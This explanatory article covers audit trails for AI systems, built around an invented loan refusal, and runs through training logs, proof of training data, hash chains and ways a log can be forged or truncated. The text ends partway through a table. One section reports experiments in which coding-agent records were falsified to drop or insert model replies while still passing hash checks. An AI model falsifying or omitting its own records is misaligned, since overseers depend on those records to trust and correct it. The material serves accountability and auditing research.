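# Audit trails for AI systems: what technical, decision and compliance records should contain

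## What an audit trail is, and the three kinds kept for AI systems

An audit trail is a dated record from which someone who was not present can reconstruct what happened and who was responsible. Accountants kept such records long before computers, so that an auditor could trace a figure in the accounts back to its invoice. Computer security specialists adopted the idea to trace who had entered a system and what they did there. Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence now also keep audit trails to find out why a system failed, to explain a decision to the person it affected, or to show a regulator that they complied with the law.

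An *event* is something worth recording that a system or a person did at a given time, such as a model update or a refused application. Scarfone and Souppaya (2023), in *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define the word more narrowly, as an observable occurrence in a computing asset. That definition suits a firewall, but with AI some of the most important events are human acts, such as a manager approving a release or a loan officer overriding the system, and these go unrecorded unless somebody enters them.

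A *log* is a time-ordered list of recorded events, which software usually writes automatically. An *audit trail* is a log, or several linked logs, complete enough and well enough protected for a reviewer to reconstruct what happened and who was responsible. Official glossaries make roughly the same distinction. One definition in NIST's *audit log* entry is a chronological record of system activities, while the fullest definition in its *audit trail* entry adds that the record must be "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events". A server that writes a million lines a day still has no audit trail if nobody can work out from them which model answered which customer.

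An *audit* is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, and audit trails are part of its evidence. The auditors may be the organisation's own staff or outsiders. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) recommends keeping a record of each audit that covers why it took place, how the auditors carried it out, what they found and who looked at the sensitive data.

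Much of the documentation that AI companies publish about their models is not an audit trail. A *model card*, for instance, is a standard summary of a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes such documents as snapshots, which staff typically compile by hand for a particular release. A card dated January can't show that an engineer changed the model's instructions in February. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) points out that a card also doesn't record individual decisions, though a decision record may cite a card as evidence. A company would have the beginnings of an audit trail if it kept every dated version of the card, the changes between versions and the name of whoever approved them.

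### A refused loan

In an invented example, Dana Reyes applies to a US lender for a $12,000 personal loan on 3 March. The lender uses another company's large language model, a program that generates text. The other company is the *provider*, the organisation that supplies an AI system, and the lender is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The provider built the model by *training* it, which means adjusting its internal numbers using a large body of examples until its outputs were good enough. Running the trained model on a new input to get an output is called *inference*, and it happens separately for each application.

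For Reyes's application, the lender's software puts together the lending policy, her details, her credit file and three similar past cases from its archive. The model outputs a refusal with a one-sentence reason, which is that her debts are too high for her income. A loan officer confirms the refusal, the lender sends the letter on 5 March, and Reyes complains in June.

The lender's engineers want to know which version of the model ran on 3 March, and whether it was secure. They need a *technical trail*, which records how people built, changed, ran and secured the system. Ojewale and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need the model version in use at the time, the prompt templates and settings, any emergency fixes, and the approvals for each. Many organisations keep this information in separate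 engineering tools, configuration files and email threads. A proper trail puts it all on one timeline. Ojewale and colleagues concede that a timeline shows the order of events but does not establish their causes. If the lender changed its prompt on 1 March and refusals then rose, somebody still has to test whether the change caused the increase.

Reyes wants to know why the lender refused her. The *decision trail* records one decision: its inputs, the model's output, the reasons, any human involvement and the outcome. Even a flawless technical log may not help her. The demonstration software that Ojewale and colleagues wrote stores a hash of each request and response, which is a short fingerprint computed from the data, along with the time taken and an optional preview of the text. Storing hashes protects privacy and would let the lender confirm that the application on file is the one the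 model processed, but nobody can read her income or the ground for refusing her from a hash.

Even a lender that keeps the full text may not record how it reached its decision. Brandes argues that organisations usually keep the inputs and the result, but less often record which rule somebody applied to get from one to the other, on whose authority and with what limits. Reyes's file might contain her application, her credit file and the letter, but nothing on whether the officer looked beyond the model's one sentence. If the officer writes an explanation in June, it may be accurate, but a reader can't tell it from a rationalisation. Brandes takes this point from US administrative law, under which courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. The lender's manual won't show what the officer did either. Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of what actually occurs, because daily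 practice tends to drift from written procedure.

A regulator has a third concern, whether the lender followed the rules. The *compliance trail* is the record showing that an organisation followed a legal or internal rule, including its tests, approvals and reports. Reyes's application is one of thousands in this trail, and the regulator may care most about whether some groups of applicants fare worse than others.

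The typical weakness of compliance records is that the form is complete but contains little information. Brandes made 164 defective variants of three invented decision records, each with a single defect, and ran them through an automatic format check. The check rejected all the variants that lacked a required field and no others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all empty. Brandes then examined 25 real statements in which online platforms gave the European Commission their reasons for restricting content. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, a problem that a regulator counting completed forms would have missed. The proportion is only indicative, because the sample is small and a language model did the coding, with Brandes checking it.

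| Trail | Question in the loan case | Main readers | Typical fields | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Which model version ran, and was it secure? | Engineers, security staff, incident investigators | Model and prompt versions, settings, software release, access, changes | Fragments in many tools that nobody can join into one timeline |
| Decision | Why did the lender refuse this person? | The applicant, complaint handlers, courts | Inputs, retrieved material, output, reasons, the officer's action, outcome | Inputs and result survive without the step between them |
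| Compliance | Did the lender follow the rules? | Compliance staff, auditors, regulators | Rule in force, tests, approvals, exceptions, notices, complaints | Complete forms with no substance |

Cobbe and colleagues argue that records should be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people who will call for an account. They argue against recording everything and leaving each reader to search for what they need. Too much material can overwhelm reviewers, and a leak of stored personal details could harm loan applicants. Separate trails still need common identifiers. Unless Reyes's decision record carries the same version number as the technical trail, the engineers and the complaint handler may give answers about different models.

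The periods for keeping the records also differ. Regulation B, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule against credit discrimination, requires lenders to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months and of business credit applications for generally 12. A retention table in Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication, lists the records covered, including applications, refusal notices and complaint correspondence. For Reyes, the 25 months start with the letter of 5 March, so the lender must keep her file until April two years later.

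The history of the model has to last longer than that. *AI System Documentation* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, favours keeping development and deployment records while the system is in development or use and for some years afterwards; commenters had proposed three or seven years. In the loan case, an applicant refused on the model's last day in service can complain two years later. If the lender deleted the version history along with the model, it would still have her refusal letter but no account of what produced it. Compliance evidence has to be kept as long, because the tests and approvals from a model's launch support every decision it later makes. For routine security logs, Scarfone and Souppaya set no retention period, and NIST asked reviewers of the draft whether it should offer guidance on choosing one.

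### Why AI complicates ordinary logging

With a conventional scoring program, an engineer could often settle a dispute by running Reyes's data through the same release again. A language model may give a different answer the second time. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the same refund request six times, and it approved the request three times. They deliberately chose close calls and left the model's random sampling on, so answers to an ordinary request would vary less.

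Turning off the randomness does not fully fix this. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word. At zero, the model always picks the likeliest word, so in theory the output never varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment in which engineers sent a large model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

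The cause was traffic on the server. A server handles several customers' requests together, and the number in the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up its figures. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives very slightly different totals. When two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one appears in the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies the number and version of the processors as further causes. In the loan case, the output could therefore have depended partly on how many other people were using the server at that moment, which no record of Reyes's own request would contain. Thinking Machines' engineers rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed and got 1,000 identical answers. The rewritten calculations were slower, and in a separate test on a smaller model they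 increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested how consistently models repeat their output on financial tasks at IBM. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical output every time, while a much larger one did so only 12.5% of the time. They conclude that models of the larger size are unfit for regulated work without further validation. That seems too strong, because they tested only one model of that size, used 16 runs per condition, and counted any change of wording as a failure even if the decision was the same. The results do support the more modest rule that the lender should save the output it acted on, because it can't count on producing it again.

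A model's decisions also depend on the other material in its input. When Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek three past cases beside each request, changing only the recorded decisions from deny to approve raised approvals by an average of 39 percentage points. For the refund request above, approvals rose from none in six to six in six, and the model justified one of them by citing a policy clause, although only the recorded decisions had changed. The largest Claude and GPT models in the study did not show this effect, but showing the facts of past cases without any decisions changed how often all six Claude and GPT models approved requests. Reyes's record therefore needs the three retrieved cases exactly as the model received them, and her one-sentence reason may omit what determined the outcome.

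Instructions and settings matter in the same way. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces weeks of complaints about its coding assistant to three changes in the software around the model. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to be brief. Each change reached different users on a different schedule, and the company's own tests at first failed to reproduce the faults. A customer who logged only the model's name would have seen the same name before and after the reasoning default changed. Changes can also be unauthorised. In a May 2025 statement reported in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review process and altered the prompt of its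 chatbot Grok to force a particular answer on a political topic.

Finally, no single company holds the whole record. In Reyes's case, the provider has the training history and perhaps the server logs, while the lender has her application and the letter. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is a legal checklist for hiring systems in Europe. It includes whether the logs record each call to an outside AI component, what the component returned, and its identifier or version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the logging work for AI agents, which are systems that carry out chains of actions by themselves. Developers build the logging, deployers configure and protect it, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keeps the agents' trails coherent.

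This division works only if each party can access the others' records. If the provider replaced the model on 1 March without changing its name, the lender's log could be complete and still record the wrong version, and only the provider could correct it. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want buyers to secure a way to audit the supplier or compel it to hand over information when they purchase a system. They cite an Australian applicant who asked how an automated system had calculated a rental subsidy and got no answer because the system was a third party's protected intellectual property.

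## Training logs: Meta's OPT-175B logbook and the open OLMo models

Only the provider knows how it built the model that turned down Dana Reyes, and its part of the technical trail starts with the training run. The model's *weights*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, start out random. A generator produces them from a number called a *seed*, and the same seed on the same machine gives the same weights. In each training *step*, the software feeds the model a batch of text, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The *loss* measures how far off the predictions were. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, by an amount that depends on a setting called the *learning rate*. A large run has tens of thousands of steps or more. At intervals the software saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights that engineers can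 test or go back to after a failure.

| Record | What to write down | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | Sources, filters, file hashes and the order of the text | Whether the model trained on a given document, and when |
| Code version | The exact software release and every change during the run | Whether a software change coincides with a change in the model |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size and limits, with the time, author and reason for each change | Whether the run followed its plan |
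| Random seed | The seeds for the starting weights and the data order | Whether somebody else could attempt the same run |
| Loss curve | Loss at each step, on training text and on text held back for testing | When the run went wrong and whether it recovered |
| Restarts | Time, cause, machines replaced and the checkpoint used | Which steps led to the final model |
| Checkpoints | Step number, hash and storage location | When a behaviour first appeared |
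| Evaluations | Test version, checkpoint tested and result | Whether the developer knew of a weakness before release |

Restarts are easy to lose from the record. When engineers return to an earlier checkpoint, they abandon the steps that came after it. A loss curve that shows only the steps they kept would make the run look uneventful.

### Meta's notes on OPT-175B

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, between November 2021 and January 2022. In May 2022 it published the on-call engineers' daily notes. This logbook has 114 pages, according to *OPT-175B*, a page of background notes on the model. Meta AI said in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) that it wanted other researchers to be able to build on the work and to see how much computing and human effort such a training run takes.

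*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts in two months on a cluster of 992 graphics processors. The engineers swapped out more than 100 machines. At each manual restart, they paused the run, tested for faulty machines, isolated them and resumed from the last checkpoint. The paper also estimates that there were 70 or more automatic restarts, a figure inferred from the difference between the number of machines swapped out and the number of manual restarts.

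The engineers also changed the run while it was under way. When the loss rose instead of falling, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. They chose checkpoints after which the signals in the model's final layer shrank, because those signals had grown without limit in the failed stretches. Early on, they lowered a cap on the size of weight adjustments from 1.0 to 0.3. They also tried a simpler method of adjusting the weights, but switched back when progress stalled. Partway through, they moved to a newer version of the training software.

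Nobody could work this out from the finished model, and the published settings would mislead anyone who tried. Zhang and colleagues' summary of their models lists a single learning rate for OPT-175B, 0.00012. The engineers planned for the rate to rise to a peak and then decline steadily, but they departed from this plan whenever they stepped in to lower it. The estimate of 75 tons for the model's carbon emissions could also mislead, because it roughly doubles when Zhang and colleagues include trial runs, smaller models and downtime. The length of the run is uncertain without the notes too. The *OPT-175B* page gives 63 days from the first date to the last but also cites an engineer's figure of 56, and it was written without searching the logbook for the missing week.

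The notes don't establish what effect the lower learning rate had, because nobody trained a second copy of the model without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publications generally leave out such details because the effect of each change is untested, and testing each one separately would greatly increase the computing bill.

### What outsiders can trace in the OLMo records

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US research institute, publishes far more of the raw material of training. According to Heineman's (2026) slides on the institute's methods, a "fully open" model comes with its weights, intermediate checkpoints, detailed recipes, all the data, code to reproduce the model, and documentation. Ai2's newest release, from 30 November 2026, is a suite of five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* lists the training data, code, evaluation results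 and 1,707 checkpoints, generally 1,000 steps apart. The download page, Ai2's *Olmicro*, also lists the full training state, which a researcher needs to resume a run from a checkpoint.

Training logs are a less regular part of these releases. Ai2's summary of what it opened with Olmicro doesn't list them. Ai2's *Language models* lists logs for OLMoE, an earlier model, and DigitalOcean's tutorial *Olmo 3* (2025) lists them for the larger family that Ai2 released in November 2025. Such logs are typically automatic measurements of loss and speed. They would show a spike at a given step, but not an engineer's reasons for her response, which Meta's notes record better.

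Ai2's *Olmo 3* advertised full traceability back to the training data, and an outside company, Goodfire, has since used it. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had studied preference training, a late stage in which developers show the model pairs of responses and mark one of each pair as better. This stage improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this problem to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it, and could then alter the examples and measure whether the problem shrank. It also found that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change no one would have thought to test for.

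Ai2's account is promotional and explains only part of the change. But Goodfire needed the individual pairs and the intermediate checkpoints to reach even this partial explanation. With only the finished model, it could have measured how often Olmo complied but could not have identified which examples contributed to the change.

Outsiders can also use published data to determine whether the developer trained on a particular document, which matters in copyright disputes. Without the data, they have to infer this from the model, often from the probabilities it assigns to the document's words. The evidence that such methods work is weak. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) cites work in which classifiers with no access to the model outperformed these methods on several published tests. In many of those tests, the documents used in training and the documents left out have different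 dates, so a classifier might succeed just by telling older text from newer. A fair test needs documents that researchers know the developer included or left out, so the study used OLMo 2.

### Why a rerun gives different weights

Having the data, code, settings and seed on record is not enough for an outsider to repeat the run and get the same model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The rounding that makes a model's answers vary with server traffic also affects training, and each step starts from the slightly altered weights left by the last. Different chips also round differently. When calculating a × b + c, one may round once and another twice. Chips from different makers produce different random numbers from the same seed, and with ordinary software, changing the number of processors changes the order of the training text.

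Some hardware faults are hard to reproduce. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes chips that silently corrupt calculations. The loss may suddenly jump, but the fault often fails to reappear when engineers stop the run and test the machine. Human interventions are easier to reproduce. *Interactive Training* (2025) presents software for adjusting a run as it proceeds, which logs every intervention so that people can replay them.

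### Checking a claimed data set

An auditor therefore can't rerun the training and look for an exact match, and a complete rerun would cost as much as the original anyway. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a procedure that needs less compute, called proof of training data. The developer hands over the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the auditor checks whether that data could have produced the model's weights.

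The procedure begins before training, when the developer has to calculate the seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items of training data, r is a random number the developer picks, and ∘ joins one value to the next. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document gives an unrelated order. A dishonest developer would find it very hard to work backwards from the finished weights to an innocent data set that could have produced them.

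The auditor next tests what the model has memorised. Choi and colleagues define memorisation of an item as the average loss on held-back text minus the loss on that item. Memorisation jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the item and then gradually fades. For each checkpoint, the auditor tests perhaps 1% of the text that the developer claims to have trained on just before that checkpoint. If the jump is missing, the developer may have invented the checkpoint.

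A weaker jump gives an upper limit on how much text the developer skipped. Suppose 10% of the changes for held-back text fall below some threshold, and 4% of the changes for the claimed training text do. Text that the model never saw should fall below the threshold 10% of the time, so the developer skipped at most about 40% of the claimed text.

Hidden additions are harder to find, because the auditor can't test for text she doesn't know about. She can look for a stretch in which the weights changed unusually far and repeat the training for that stretch alone. No rerun matches exactly, so she accepts a result that is close enough. Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights. Retraining exposed an undeclared addition of computer code equal to 5% of the data in one stretch. The seed and memorisation checks used 1.3% as much computing as the original training,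 excluding any retraining.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions, so it can't yet detect a copyright violation or a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. It also fails for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because those data don't exist beforehand and so can't be hashed. A later proposal, *PoTS* (2025), checks the run while it is under way. The auditor trains a parallel copy and raises an alarm if the developer's weights drift further from it than normal variation would explain. This could catch tampering early, but it requires the auditor to do training too.

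Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn removed the need for tolerance. They fixed the order of every addition, tied each random number to a position in the sequence, and defined a stream of text that stays the same on any number of processors. Nvidia, Apple and ordinary computer chips should therefore produce identical weights. The team trained a model with 1.6 billion weights for 80,957 steps and published a hash for each step. Engineering problems broke the run into seven segments. After each restart, the engineers compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones, a far stricter check than seeing whether the loss curve looks right.

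Training ran about five times slower than with ordinary software on the same 48 processors, not counting the hashing, which took roughly six seconds of a typical 28-second step. Partly for this reason, the team used a tenth as much text as Ai2 did for a comparable OLMo 2 model, and their model scored 50.1 on a ten-task benchmark, against 61.5 for Ai2's. An auditor can replay any step on one machine, but replaying them all on one of the original processors would take around three years. Gensyn's solution is to have many auditors check separate steps, but any step that nobody picks goes unchecked. The auditors also have to rely on Gensyn's proprietary arithmetic library. If every step matched, they would know that the published data and code produced the weights, but not that the data were harmless.

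### What developers disclose in 2026

Few developers publish anything like Meta's logbook. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) cites it as an example of what earlier teams released only "on rare occasions". Some companies publish totals instead. For its later Llama 3 model, Meta counted interruptions by cause over 54 days, including 35 from network switches and cables, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. ByteDance counted 9,582 manual interruptions across its language-model training in three months, mostly because engineers were changing code to speed up training or try new configurations. Such totals are useful for planning a data centre, but a reviewer can't tell from them which change went into which model.

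The developers of the leading closed models, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, disclose less about training. According to Donaghy and colleagues, customers cannot know these models' architecture or how their training proceeded. Developers of open-weight models such as Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek release the finished weights and discuss some of their data and methods, but keep the rest proprietary.

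Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, which has its own alternative to promote, report sceptically that closed AI companies give safety as their reason for restricting access to their flagship models. The safety argument has some force for a detailed training recipe, which might help somebody build a dangerous system, but it seems weak for a dated list of restarts.

Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding data and code from the public than from an auditor. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer could first give the auditor only hashes of its data and weights, then supply the full versions on a secure, isolated cluster that both sides trust. The hashes would commit the developer to one version of the record before the auditor saw any of it.

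## A tamper-evident record from training to release

Ojewale and colleagues at Brown University extend hashing from training data to everything that happens to a language model, including its daily use. Their design records software changes, test results and management approvals in one *tamper-evident* log, which lets a reviewer detect later alterations but does not prevent them.

### Capture, store and use

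The capture layer consists of small programs called emitters, which sit inside the tools engineers already use and write an entry for each event. An emitter in the training software records the start of a run, each checkpoint and each test result. Another in the release software records which version went live and for which users. On the server, emitters record requests, triggered safety filters and incidents.

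The store layer is an append-only file or database, so software can add entries but not edit them. The use layer gives auditors tools to check the record for tampering, pull out every entry about one model, compare two releases or export a portion for a regulator. The export can itself become an entry, recording who looked at which evidence.

Every entry has the same twelve fields, of which only the signature is optional. In the loan case, suppose the lender's risk committee approved version 4 of the prompt, but an engineer put version 5 into service on 1 March. The entry might look like this:

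| Fields | Example | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Event identifier, timestamp | Event 2, 1 March, 09:15 | Puts events in order |
| System, actor | Loan-screening service, release engineer | Identifies who or what acted |
| Event type | Serving configuration changed | Separates changes from approvals, tests and incidents |
| Model, dataset and deployment identifiers | The provider's model version, the archive of past cases, the live loan service | Joins entries from different tools |
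| Details | Prompt version 5 replaces version 4 | Gives the substance of the change |
| Previous hash, current hash | 97, 73 (in the toy arithmetic below) | Exposes later edits |
| Signature | Made with the lender's key | Ties the entry to its writer |

An industry can add its own rules to these fields. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk systems might require an approval before every deployment. Software could then flag the change to version 5, since the only approval on file covers version 4.

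### Approvals and waivers as events

Ojewale and colleagues define three types of event that people enter manually to record human decisions between training and release. An *approval* authorises an action, such as using a dataset or releasing a model to more customers. A *risk waiver* permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or a limited group of users. An *attestation* is a statement that something is true, for instance that a licence covers the training data. Each entry names the person responsible and gives the reasons, the models or data it covers, any conditions, and the supporting test reports or tickets.

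The waiver may be the most useful of these. If the lender released a new prompt before finishing its fairness tests, a reviewer would usually find only a missing test, and couldn't tell whether somebody had accepted the risk or forgotten the test. A waiver records who accepted the risk, why, and when that acceptance expires.

In Ojewale and colleagues' invented case of the unsuitable mortgage, a model risk committee approves a base model and a set of customer-service transcripts to train it further. Engineers then release the resulting assistant to some web and mobile users, while human loan officers keep authority over lending. Months later, a loan officer passes on the customer's complaint.

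With the proposed trail, the investigators could retrieve every entry about the assistant around that date. They would learn which transcripts were used in training, how the model scored when the bank signed it off, and when this customer's group of users gained access. They would also see which prompt and product-catalogue connection were in use that day, and who gave each approval and why. The dates would show whether the bank had extended the assistant beyond its pilot group before anyone approved the extension. The investigators would still have to interview staff. They would also have to find the conversation itself, because the trail may contain only its hash and a pointer to a more restricted log.

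An approval entry is weaker evidence when the team that needed the approval also wrote the entry. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an AI agent that emails a document to a press address. The agent's log shows that somebody clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the firm's policy requires a permission naming the recipient and the file. The separate server that issues permissions has none for this email, so the email broke the policy. By the same reasoning, the lender's risk committee should keep its own record of the exact prompt it approved, and the lender's engineers should link to that record instead of writing their own statement that the committee agreed. Neither record would establish whether the committee understood what it was approving.

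### A hash chain in three events

A hash of a single entry reveals whether that entry has changed, but not whether someone has removed an entry or swapped two. A *hash chain* deals with this by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∘ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of event i, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous event, ∘ joins the two, and H is the hash function. The first event has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value in place of the previous hash.

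A toy hash makes the steps easy to follow. Give each letter its place in the alphabet (a = 1, z = 26) and each digit its own value, and add them up. Then add three times the previous hash and keep the last two digits. The starting value is 0. Three events from the loan case give this chain:

| Event | Sum of letters and digits | Three times the previous hash | Total | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
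| approve 4 | 97 | 0 | 97 | 97 |
| deploy 5 | 82 | 291 | 373 | 73 |
| refuse | 74 | 219 | 293 | 93 |

Suppose someone at the lender changes "deploy 5" to "deploy 4" so that the live prompt appears to match the approved one. When an auditor repeats the arithmetic, the first event still gives 97. The second gives 81 + 291 = 372, so its hash should be 72, but the stored hash is 73 and the check fails. If the forger also changes 73 to 72, the second event passes but the third fails, because 74 + 216 = 290 gives a hash of 90 and the log has 93.

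The toy hash would be easy to cheat because it has only a hundred possible values. The Brown software uses SHA-256, a standard function with about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a forger has no realistic chance of finding a match by luck.

### Deleted endings and recomputed chains

The forger can also replace 93 with 90, which gives the chain 97, 72, 90, in which every step is correct. Or she could delete the refusal, leaving 97 and 73, which also pass. A plain chain therefore cannot rule out tampering by anyone who can rewrite the file, so Ojewale and colleagues claim too much when they write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes screening software for AI agents that design genomes, explains that truncation goes unnoticed because cutting a valid chain short leaves another valid chain.

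An intruder often has the most reason to delete a log's newest entries, because they include the break-in. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik named such deletion the truncation attack and found that an influential earlier scheme was vulnerable to it. In that scheme, the machine seals each entry with a secret key, then uses an irreversible calculation to turn the key into a new one. An intruder who steals the current key can't forge earlier entries, but she can delete them from the end of the file, because no single seal covers the whole log. Ma and Tsudik solve this by merging every seal into one running total and erasing the separate seals. The intruder can't take the deleted entries' contribution back out of the total, so the shortened log fails the check.

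This protects the log against someone who breaks into the logging machine. Ma and Tsudik assume that the machine works correctly until an attacker takes it over, but a regulator may suspect the lender. A dishonest lender could save Monday's log, total and key, then restore all three on Friday, removing the entries made in between.

Digital signatures have a similar limit. The lender signs each entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An engineer who edits the log without the private key can recompute the hashes but can't forge the signatures. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a separate key for each writer or organisation, so that reviewers can also tell whose entry they are reading. But the lender has its own key, so it can still rewrite its entries and sign them again.

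Somebody other than the lender needs a copy of the latest hash, preferably with the number of entries, to detect the tampering. If the provider had received the hash 93 and the count of three on 3 March, it could reject both the recomputed chain ending in 90 and the shortened one ending in 73. The lender could also print the hash on Reyes's refusal letter.

Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) traces the practice to 1991 work by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta. A company called Surety has used their work since 1995 to prove when documents existed. According to Surety's *Our Technology*, the company publishes a summary hash every week in *The New York Times*. Surety would have to replace every surviving copy of the newspaper to rewrite an old entry unnoticed.

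More recent designs use online equivalents. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, in which operators copy the latest hash to cloud storage that blocks edits, or to a public log. The location matters because the lender may also control the cloud account. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders must still trust the operator if an append-only log is run within the operator's own organisation.

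A dishonest lender might also keep two chains and show one to the regulator and the other to Reyes. To prevent this, the technical specification *tlog cosignature* has outside witnesses sign a log's latest checkpoint, a summary of the log so far. Each witness signs only after checking that the checkpoint is consistent with the log's earlier state, and readers can require signatures from several witnesses. Witnesses don't need to read the whole log each time. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* arranges the hashes in a tree, so that proving an entry is still in a log of a million takes roughly twenty hashes.

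Outside copies protect only the entries made before the last copy. If the lender relied on a weekly notice alone, it could delete up to a week of entries without contradicting any published notice.

Signatures also help when the trail crosses from one company to another. The provider is unlikely to show the lender its training records, so Ojewale and colleagues propose that the provider publish a *signed pointer* instead. The pointer gives the location and number of an entry in the provider's log, plus a few harmless details such as the model version and the hash of its weights. The lender stores the pointer with Reyes's decision. This helps Reyes only if somebody, such as a regulator, has the power to demand the full entry and check that it matches the pointer. If the provider has deleted the entry, the pointer is evidence that it once existed.

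### False entries and missing ones

Hashes can reveal changes made after the software writes an entry, but if the entry was false to begin with, they protect the falsehood. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Aider, a program that lets a language model edit code and records what the model did. They added a hash chain to the record, then made the program falsify the record as it wrote it. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

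Omissions can also be accidental. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, another widely used coding program. When the model requested several actions in one reply, the program rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single action, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault, or a similar one, left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, and each record appeared complete. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* describes a fault in office software, since repaired, that let users access file contents through Microsoft's AI assistant without leaving an entry in the audit log.

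Zhao gives a short proof that no improvement to the chain can solve this. In the loan case, the lender might send two refusals in March, both of which a loan officer has approved. Or it might send the same two and a third that nobody approved, and log nothing about the third. The entries, signatures and outside copies of the hash would be identical in both cases. An auditor who reads only these can't honestly certify that an officer approved every refusal, because her evidence would be the same if one had gone out without approval.

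She needs a record that the lender doesn't write. A credit bureau, for example, logs each request for an applicant's file, and the provider's servers log each call to the model. If the bureau counted 900 requests for loan applications in March and the lender's trail has 880, somebody has to account for the other 20. Some may be applicants who withdrew, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the lender hid a refusal.

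Dai and colleagues measured how much a second record helps by keeping their own ledger of the traffic between each program and its model. They then checked the ledger and the program's record against each other. On one set of runs, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. On another set, the best AI reader with only the program's record detected about half of the alterations. The researchers had full control of the test environment, but an auditor visiting a bank would not. Still, none of the 16 agent programs they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program itself, so even a partial second record would be an improvement.

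### Acknowledged but not yet stored

A system can also lose entries in a crash, without any tampering. Software usually writes new data to memory first, because that is fast, and to disk a moment later. If the lender's system reports a decision as soon as the entry is in memory, and the power fails before the entry reaches the disk, the decision takes effect but its record is lost. The missing entry was the newest, so the surviving chain still passes every check.

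*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) argues that no queue or cryptography can remove this gap, because a system must either wait for the disk or acknowledge a record that it may lose. Beshane's earlier design logged in the background, and the released software did not reproduce its published performance figures. The new version drops the cryptographic proof that the old one advertised and returns a signed receipt for each decision. The receipt contains the record's position in the sequence and whether the disk had confirmed the write. A customer who keeps the receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record.

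Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four threads (streams of work running at once):

| What the system does before it answers | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the request against the policy, with no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
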